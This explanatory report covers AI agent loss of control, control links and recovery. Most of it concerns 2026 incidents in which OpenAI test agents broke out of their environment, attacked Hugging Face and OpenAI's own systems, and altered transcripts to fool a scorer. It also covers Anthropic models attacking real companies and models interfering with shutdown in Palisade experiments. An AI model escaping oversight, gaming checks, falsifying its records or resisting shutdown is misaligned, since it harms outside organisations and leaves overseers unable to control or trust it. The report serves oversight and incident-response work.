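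The system also needs a rule for actions that were waiting when permission lapsed. In *HALO* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they run, a blocked action can never run on its old permission. The agent has to submit a new version with current evidence and a new single-use token, and that version goes through every check again. Oktenli asks for a similar rule for weapons, so that an approval based on one sensor picture can't carry over to another.

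### Agents in data centres

An AI agent usually has at least two important links. One connects its tools to the model, and the other connects both to the people or programs supervising them. If the first fails, the agent stops because its tools can't reach the model, which plans each step. Anything it has already started, such as a script or a scheduled job, may keep running. If only the second fails, the model and tools can keep working together. Unless somebody has built in another rule, the agent continues with its last instruction.

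A failed control link is a bigger problem when agents have started other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents "continue running invisibly and ungoverned". The framework recommends passing the interruption down to the sub-agents and checking authority at every privileged action instead of once at the start. However, the interruption can't be passed down if the link it depends on has failed.

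A permission that expires unless someone renews it needs no signal to end it. Computer scientists have used such permissions, called leases, since at least the 1980s to stop a crashed machine from holding a shared file forever. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites work on a similar idea for swarms of AI agents, called "Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials". A heartbeat is a regular message that shows a program is still running, so a credential bound to one should lapse when the messages stop.

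The length of a lease involves the same trade-off as that of an expiring chip licence, but over seconds instead of weeks. An agent that takes five actions a second on a 60-second lease can take up to 300 more actions after its supervisor disappears. A five-second lease cuts that to 25, but then a six-second network fault stops every agent in the building. The tool or service the agent is using must also check the lease, because an agent that enforces its own expiry could ignore it or set back the clock.

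Permissions that expire are still uncommon in the research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to revoke them while the agent was running or to let them expire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further than most by proposing that access rights last only as long as an agent keeps meeting measures of trust.

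Agents in use can also gain permissions over time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how several production agents reuse their users' approvals. After approvals had built up over ordinary, harmless tasks, it measured how many actions that would have needed approval at the start now went through without it. How fast this number grew depended on how broadly a product reused each approval and how closely the new work resembled the old. An approval may therefore come to cover much more than the user first agreed to. If the user then loses contact with the agent, it continues to act with the permissions it has accumulated.

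Automatic repair creates a further problem, which has no close parallel in drones. Companies build their software to repair broken connections, and it treats a connection that somebody cut on purpose the same as one that broke. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor who cuts a relay to stop a group of agents from dispatching goods. A repair agent finds the break and builds a replacement, and the forbidden dispatches start again, though no agent meant to disobey. The paper would let the repair agent only propose a repair. A separate process, which the agents can't modify, would approve the repair only if it keeps the restriction in force.

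Nobody seems to have published an account of how a working fleet of agents should behave when it loses its control link, of the sort a drone's operator has to prepare before flying. Such an account would state how long each kind of agent may run without contact from its supervisor, what it may still do after that, and who can restore its permissions. It would also include the results of cutting the link on purpose. OpenAI plans an automatic stop in test runs for when staff don't answer an alarm, which covers one kind of lost contact. The research papers propose mechanisms and mostly leave the settings to whoever uses them.

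The settings are hard to choose because stopping isn't always safe for software either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them split between two systems, neither complete. The equivalent of a drone's holding point would be to finish or undo the current step and start nothing new, and somebody has to define what that means for each kind of task.

Someone also has to have the power to renew the system's permission to operate. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, no company or other body may, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A vendor that controlled the renewals could disable such a system by letting its permission lapse, so the military would presumably want to issue them itself.

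Expiry also works only on what the company controls. An agent whose permission has expired loses access to files, tools and accounts that check for a current permission, but a copy of the model on somebody else's machine can keep running because nothing there checks for one.

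## Detecting a malfunction and stopping the system

Expiring permissions work on an agent that has lost contact with its supervisor, but not on one that misbehaves while still in contact, because its renewals keep arriving. In that case, somebody has to notice the misbehaviour, judge how serious it is, stop the agent, and then check that everything has stopped. Damage can continue through all four steps, so an instant off switch is of little use if nobody notices the problem for a week.

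OpenAI went through these steps in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The alert that made OpenAI act came about eight days after the break-in began. Staff began stopping the agents five and a half hours later, but took another ten days to find and shut down one remaining checkpoint.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used this model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment instead.

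The first signs came during training in May, when agents whose tasks needed files they could not reach began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

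On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They had not discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

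Such an alarm is hard to judge during a hacking test, because the agents' job is to break into things. But their job did not include exchanging messages, and the responders knew they were doing so. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons or say who could have overruled them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That omission matters because this was the most important decision.

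Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that somebody had taken it over with administrator powers. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes the agents had used. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand its significance.

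OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but does not name who approved the restart in its account of those days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had found another way to set up a message board. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the first board existed.

OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. That may help explain its response in early July. Its security team found the flaw in the compromised service and closed it, as security teams do, but this did not change the agents' tendency to look for another.

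Months earlier, two employees had reportedly told top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives had answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces this account from the *New York Times*, which based it on the employees' statements and on messages it saw. If the account is right, the on-call staff were working in a company whose leaders had already made clear that they did not want delays.

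### The victim noticed first

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July.

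OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' role until a week after the breach, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

A second break-in, this time into OpenAI's own systems, finally led the company to act. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July its security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Shortly before 17:00 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

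Responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. By then the response had grown beyond on-call staff, and teams across OpenAI were reporting to senior executives. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

### Stopping the agents and finding what was left

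OpenAI had no single switch for stopping the agents, so in July responders had to stop the active runs, prevent new ones from starting and remove what the agents had built. In the first hours of 20 July they ended six programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By the end of that day OpenAI had blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut off most of the research network's outgoing traffic. It is now building a tool that can halt test runs across the company by type of work, agent or test.

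The next steps concerned the model:

- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and locked its weights.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference, the running of a trained model, for the research model and models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

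The report on 23 July was therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, for six days. OpenAI does not explain how it missed the checkpoint, and does not indicate that the checkpoint caused any harm. A search that starts with the busiest systems can easily overlook a rarely used copy. A complete custody register would have shown responders that this checkpoint existed.

Stopping every copy of one model may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders therefore had to look for both the agents and what they had left behind.

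### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

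ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read transcripts of what they had done and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

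The same expectation led agents to tamper with their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain altered entries that show a different command from the one the agent ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

But a faked transcript would mislead people just as well. Responders read transcripts to judge whether an alarm is serious, so they need a second record that the agent cannot change. The agents' written reasoning partly served that purpose here, because they did not seem interested in altering it and often wrote plainly in it what they were trying to do.

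The attack on Hugging Face faded without OpenAI stopping it. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the May message boards, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response to the incident and the effectiveness of its safeguards. As a result, nobody outside the company has published an examination of why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who restarted it on 7 July.

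OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

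The estimates of scale are fairly solid despite these limits. To check that their data was complete, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that they had the transcripts behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The limits matter more for the accounts of what agents were trying to do, which rely on Sol's choice and summary of examples.

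Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, mainly object that the company that lost control of the model also chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed that outsiders should not have to depend on companies' goodwill. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, thinks the break-in to OpenAI's own systems was even more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in also matters most for stopping an agent, because people can lose control of the machines they would use to stop it.

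### Pause unless it is a false alarm

OpenAI has since introduced monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

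On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have needed proof that the alarm was false to continue, and they had evidence that it was real. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both examples apply only if the alerts would have counted as severe.

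Software can still do a lot in thirty minutes. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the company's reconstruction, cited in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. That averages 2.7 actions a minute, or about 80 in half an hour. OpenAI told Axios that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

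OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Such a warning helps only if staff respond to it differently than they did to the June alert, which came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

Frequent false alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose OpenAI monitors 50,000 agent runs a day, and one harmless run in 10,000 causes a severe alert. Staff would get five false alarms a day. If a real emergency happened every ten days, they would handle about 50 false alarms before each one, and might dismiss the real alert too quickly. An independent person who regularly reviewed dismissed alerts could notice if staff were dismissing them too quickly.

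The American nuclear forces have had to make similar judgments with much higher stakes. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the satellites and radars. These showed no missiles, so the crews shut the engines down. Commanders could easily reverse this precaution, just as staff can usually resume a paused test run. Pausing an agent that is running a service people depend on is harder, and OpenAI wrote its rule with research and testing in mind.

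Rules about alerts don't help when the monitor misses the problem. According to Axios, Anthropic tested an automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time, so it succeeded in at least 23% of the trials. If its failures had been independent, ten runs at that rate would have missed only about three of the 40 attacks entirely. Because the monitor kept missing the same attacks, running it again adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

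Another weakness of monitors that read an agent's reasoning is that they depend on the agent disclosing it. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites research showing that models do not always disclose their actual reasoning in the text they write before acting. OpenAI's agents were unusually open about their plans, but a different model might not be.

### When to escalate

Besides pausing a test, somebody has to decide when an incident is serious enough to involve senior managers, other companies or the government. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports.

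IST offers the kind of scale that RAND found missing. It is based on seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and obtaining resources without permission.

| Level | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
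| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control measures have failed and harm is happening on a large scale |

On 6 August IST placed the Hugging Face attack at Level 2, together with incidents reported by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. It chose that level because the behaviour had reached real systems and the incidents shared one sign, acquiring resources without authorisation.

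IST's own criteria could support a higher level. IST identified two signs in the Hugging Face attack, which meets one criterion for Level 3. In the British case, where an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, IST identified three, which meets one criterion for Level 4. The published scale joins its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. Later that month, METR and Redwood's findings about altered transcripts added some evidence of concealment.

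The same set of incidents can be rated Level 2 or Level 4 on this scale, so people can't rely on it to settle an urgent disagreement. It also does not specify what anyone must do at each level or who decides. IST designed it mainly to track the overall level of risk, and it may work better for that.

OpenAI's planned triggers are narrower and easier to apply, and each will have a set response. They include an attempt to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. On 27 June responders had already seen agents coordinate without permission, so under such a trigger the decision would have gone to someone more senior. OpenAI also intends to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests this was not clear enough in July.

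Other proposals deal with larger emergencies. Gruetzemacher first distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, for bringing in other countries while their help can still make a difference.

### Why a system might accept being stopped

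All these procedures are easier if the agent does not resist. In *The Off-Switch Game*, first published in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, the machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

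Suppose the machine thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

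The machine does better by deferring because the person's decision gives it information. If the person switches it off, that means the action would have been bad.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring to them is worth 5. At 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting alone, and at higher error rates the machine does better by ignoring the person.

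The break-even point depends on how confident the machine is. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, deferring pays only when

*e* < 1 − *p*.

The right-hand side is the machine's own estimate of the chance that it would be wrong to act, so the machine defers only to a person who errs less often than that. A machine that is 99% sure it is right to act will defer only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time.

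This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified, but dangerous if it is not. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with a mistaken model of what people value may ignore an instruction to shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised the related objection that once a machine has learned everything it can about people's wishes, it has no reason to defer to their decisions because it can learn nothing new from them.

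The simple game also assumes that asking has no downside, that the machine cannot mislead the person, and that the person has the relevant information. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the last assumption in 2024. They found that a machine can sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational, because it knows something the person does not.

A more basic assumption is that the machine's reward depends on what the person wants. Suppose instead that it gets +10 for a passing score and nothing if somebody stops it, whatever people think of its methods. Continuing is then worth 10, and deferring can never be worth more. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Making the agents less certain about what people wanted would not have helped, because they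 already knew that people would object.

The game is therefore a better guide to what developers should aim for than to how current agents behave. It gives a machine a reason to accept correction, provided developers can give it the right goal and keep it suitably uncertain.

### Shutdown experiments

In experiments published in 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested how models respond to an actual shutdown. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. A model could allow the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown program and finish the problems.

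IST reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 early trials. The number fell to seven when Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Later tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in some versions of the tests a model interfered up to 97% of the time despite being told not to.

One explanation is that the instructions conflicted. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in July 2025 with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, both models complied every time. Palisade then tried clearer instructions, which reduced interference but did not eliminate it in some models.

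Another explanation is that training rewards models for getting around obstacles, and a shutdown is one such obstacle. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports this indirectly. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their normal tools did not work, and that some received rewards for it.

Self-preservation is the most alarming possible explanation. Palisade found that models interfered with shutdown more often when told they would never run again. But the models might also have responded this way because the statement resembles stories about machines that refuse to die, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

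The large effect of a single added instruction suggests that conflicting goals caused most of o3's interference. But conflicting goals do not easily explain why Palisade also found that models disobeyed more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which models should treat as more important than a user's request.

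The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Clearer instructions would resolve a conflict between goals, but a trained habit would require changes to training. The person trying to stop the agent faces the same immediate problem in either case.

Palisade's experiments also put the shutdown program where the model could change it. They therefore show whether a model will leave an off switch alone, but not whether it could defeat one out of its reach. An operator can end a model's process from a separate machine, but must be sure the agent cannot get into that machine. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July records no attempt by the agents to stop responders from ending their runs. By the time the responders began, however, the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

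## Recovery, clean-up and return to service

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. By the time OpenAI's responders ended the test runs in July 2026, the agents had left files, accounts and stolen passwords in several organisations' systems. Somebody had to find all of it, make it harmless, tell the owners and decide when testing could start again. Custodians of nuclear weapons have had to do similar work after accidents, with mixed results.

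### Four nuclear recoveries

The dates and quantities below come mostly from the official summaries that Reese compiled.

| Accident | Loss | Search and recovery | What stayed behind | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tybee Island, Georgia, 1958 | One bomb without its nuclear capsule | Ten weeks of searching, without success | The bomb | Official summary public by 1981 |
| Palomares, Spain, 1966 | Four hydrogen bombs | Three found on land within a day, the fourth raised from the sea after 80 days | Plutonium in the soil | Public admission of a missing bomb after about six weeks |
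| Thule, Greenland, 1968 | Four hydrogen bombs, all burned | Four months of removing ice and debris | Some contamination and probably one uranium part | Denmark informed at once |
| Damascus, Arkansas, 1980 | One missile warhead | Found within hours | A wrecked silo | Air Force would not confirm that there was a warhead |

On 5 February 1958, a B-47 bomber collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia. The bomber's pilot tried three times to land, then dropped the bomb into the shallow water off Tybee Island, because a crash on the runway might have set off its conventional explosive. Divers and sonar teams searched three square miles. They gave up on 16 April, and the military considered the bomb irretrievably lost.

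The Air Force reviewed the case again in 2001 and recommended leaving the bomb alone. Without a nuclear capsule, it could not cause a nuclear explosion. It probably lay under several feet of mud, where its conventional explosive would harm nobody, but digging it up could set off the explosive and kill the recovery crew. Nobody knew its location. In 2004 a retired officer who had been searching privately reported raised radiation levels in the area, which the Air Force investigated and attributed to natural minerals.

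This case for leaving the bomb depends heavily on the missing capsule, but one document, a Pentagon official's 1966 letter to Congress, describes the Tybee bomb as a complete weapon. The official later said he had been mistaken, and the receipt the pilot signed before the flight records a dummy capsule.

At Palomares, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker. Two of its four bombs hit the ground and their conventional explosive went off, scattering plutonium over the fields. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1958 that a crash could do this and might force evacuations and a clean-up. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and plants while Spanish officials monitored the work. Crews ploughed less contaminated soil under. Surveys still found plutonium decades later, and in 2015 the two governments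 agreed in principle to remove more.

The Thule crash left wreckage on sea ice, and crews wanted to remove it before the summer melt. They took away 237,000 cubic feet (about 6,700 cubic metres) of ice, snow, water and debris. In 2008 the BBC reported that the Americans had left a bomb under the ice. A study for the Danish government concluded in 2009 that the accident had destroyed all four bombs, and that an underwater search in 1968 had been for a single uranium part. Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, and the crash also revealed flights that most Danes had not known about.

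The Damascus accident began on the evening of 18 September 1980, when an airman working in a Titan II missile silo dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The explosion threw the warhead out of the silo, and it landed near the gate without detonating or leaking. While state officials were trying to protect nearby residents, the Air Force would not tell them whether there was a warhead. Its policy was normally to neither confirm nor deny the presence of a nuclear weapon, though it could make an exception if the public was in danger.

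### Looking for a bomb at sea

At Palomares the Navy had to find one bomb in a large area of deep water. Its analysts divided the seabed into sections, gave each a probability of containing the bomb, and revised the probabilities as searches failed to find it.

Suppose one area holds 50% of the probability, and a search of it has an 80% chance of detecting the bomb if it is there. The searchers find nothing. Either the bomb is in the area and they missed it, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or it is somewhere else, which had a probability of 0.5. The chance that it is in the searched area is now

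0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

The other areas together have risen from 50% to 83%, so the next search should probably go there. In general, an area with probability *p*, searched with detection chance *d*, drops to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

An accurate value for *d* is important. If the search had only a 20% chance of detecting the bomb, an empty result would lower the area's share from 50% to just 44%. Sonar and divers can easily miss a bomb under several feet of mud, so the search of three square miles at Tybee is fairly weak evidence that the bomb is not in them.

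John Craven, a Navy scientist who worked on the Palomares search, later gave the probability method much of the credit. But the Navy also had a witness, a fisherman named Francisco Simó Orts, who had seen a parachute come down at sea and could show where. The small submarine *Alvin* found the bomb on 15 March, about half a mile down. A line broke as the Navy tried to lift the bomb, which slid away and went missing for nine days. An underwater robot helped bring it up on 7 April.

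The Navy knew it was looking for exactly one bomb and could stop when it found it. Someone cleaning up after an AI agent usually doesn't know how many accounts, files or copies there are. If an agent left ten things behind and a search has an 80% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is about 11%. Repeating the search helps only if it doesn't keep missing the same things.

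### Cleaning up after an agent

For an AI agent, recovery involves at least four jobs: stopping every copy, replacing exposed credentials, removing what the agent left behind, and telling the people affected. OpenAI overlooked a rarely used checkpoint for six days because its inventory was incomplete, and the other three jobs were larger than stopping the copies.

Replacing credentials is harder than it looks because some credentials can create others. On 19 July, agents used a stolen key to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the agents' administrator accounts would have achieved little if that key had still worked. The agents had also taken dozens of keys from Hugging Face that belonged to other companies' services, and each owner had to cancel its own keys.

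According to its technical report, OpenAI wiped the computers it knew its agents had compromised and rebuilt the whole cluster, including its database and storage. This is slower than deleting whatever looks suspicious, but it doesn't require responders to recognise every hidden change.

OpenAI could not clean systems that belonged to others, so Hugging Face had to clean its own servers. From 9 to 13 July, the agents had also used a stranger's account at an outside storage company to keep credentials and other files. OpenAI arranged to preserve these files as evidence and then remove them because they were a hazard. If responders had deleted everything first, they might have lost the Hugging Face credentials that showed whom the agents had attacked.

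After a nuclear accident, crews can stop before they have removed everything, and leaving only 1% of the plutonium in a field is a good result. Reese gives a screening level of 0.2 microcuries per square metre of soil, below which a clean-up may not be necessary. A digital clean-up has no such level. A single working key can restore an intruder's full access, so leaving even 1% of the stolen keys in use may be nearly as bad as leaving them all.

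One advantage of AI is that developers can return a damaged model to an earlier state. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also changed the training tasks, since otherwise the model would probably have learned the same behaviour again. Rolling back a model works only if someone can tell when the problem began, and it doesn't help outsiders whose systems the model has already entered.

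### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A fourth was found in August. In every case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

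- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
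- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Each incident needed a different kind of clean-up. A company can restore deleted records only if it has a backup. The software registry's own security systems removed the malicious package from the registry, but not from the computers that had already installed it. Nobody can take back data that an agent has copied. Mythos 5 had set up a collection point and sent the security company's credentials there, so the only sure remedy is to replace them.

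Anthropic notified its partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reached two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had caught its intruders without help, but these organisations might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

The fourth incident shows how a search can miss a whole category of runs. Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts for its first review, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. By then, at least six months had passed since the break-in.

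Anthropic then searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases does not prove that the search finds nearly everything. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each case would still find all four about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard these results can't rule out a search that misses half.

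Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted relying so much on what Claude said it believed. An organisation that received only the July notice would have had too mild an account of what had attacked it. Sending the notice early was still right, because a victim needs to know quickly which passwords to change, and the model's motives can be explained later.

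### Telling the people affected

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's research models entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the same, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

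Albanese was angry anyway. He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. The Australian public heard about the breach about two weeks after Services Australia did, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

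The 84 days cover two delays, one before OpenAI discovered the access and one after. Only the second is a failure to notify, but both hurt the victim, who doesn't yet know to change passwords or check neighbouring systems. Evidence can also disappear: if the portal had kept its access records for 90 days, for example, Services Australia would have had six days left to save them.

OpenAI had also been late to disclose an incident earlier in the year, when a group of its agents took over a German wiki. It confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In early September it promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout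 cyberattacks* (2026).

Some reporting is now compulsory. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main rules:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show some other way that it meets the binding law behind it.
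- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other critical safety incidents have a limit of 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

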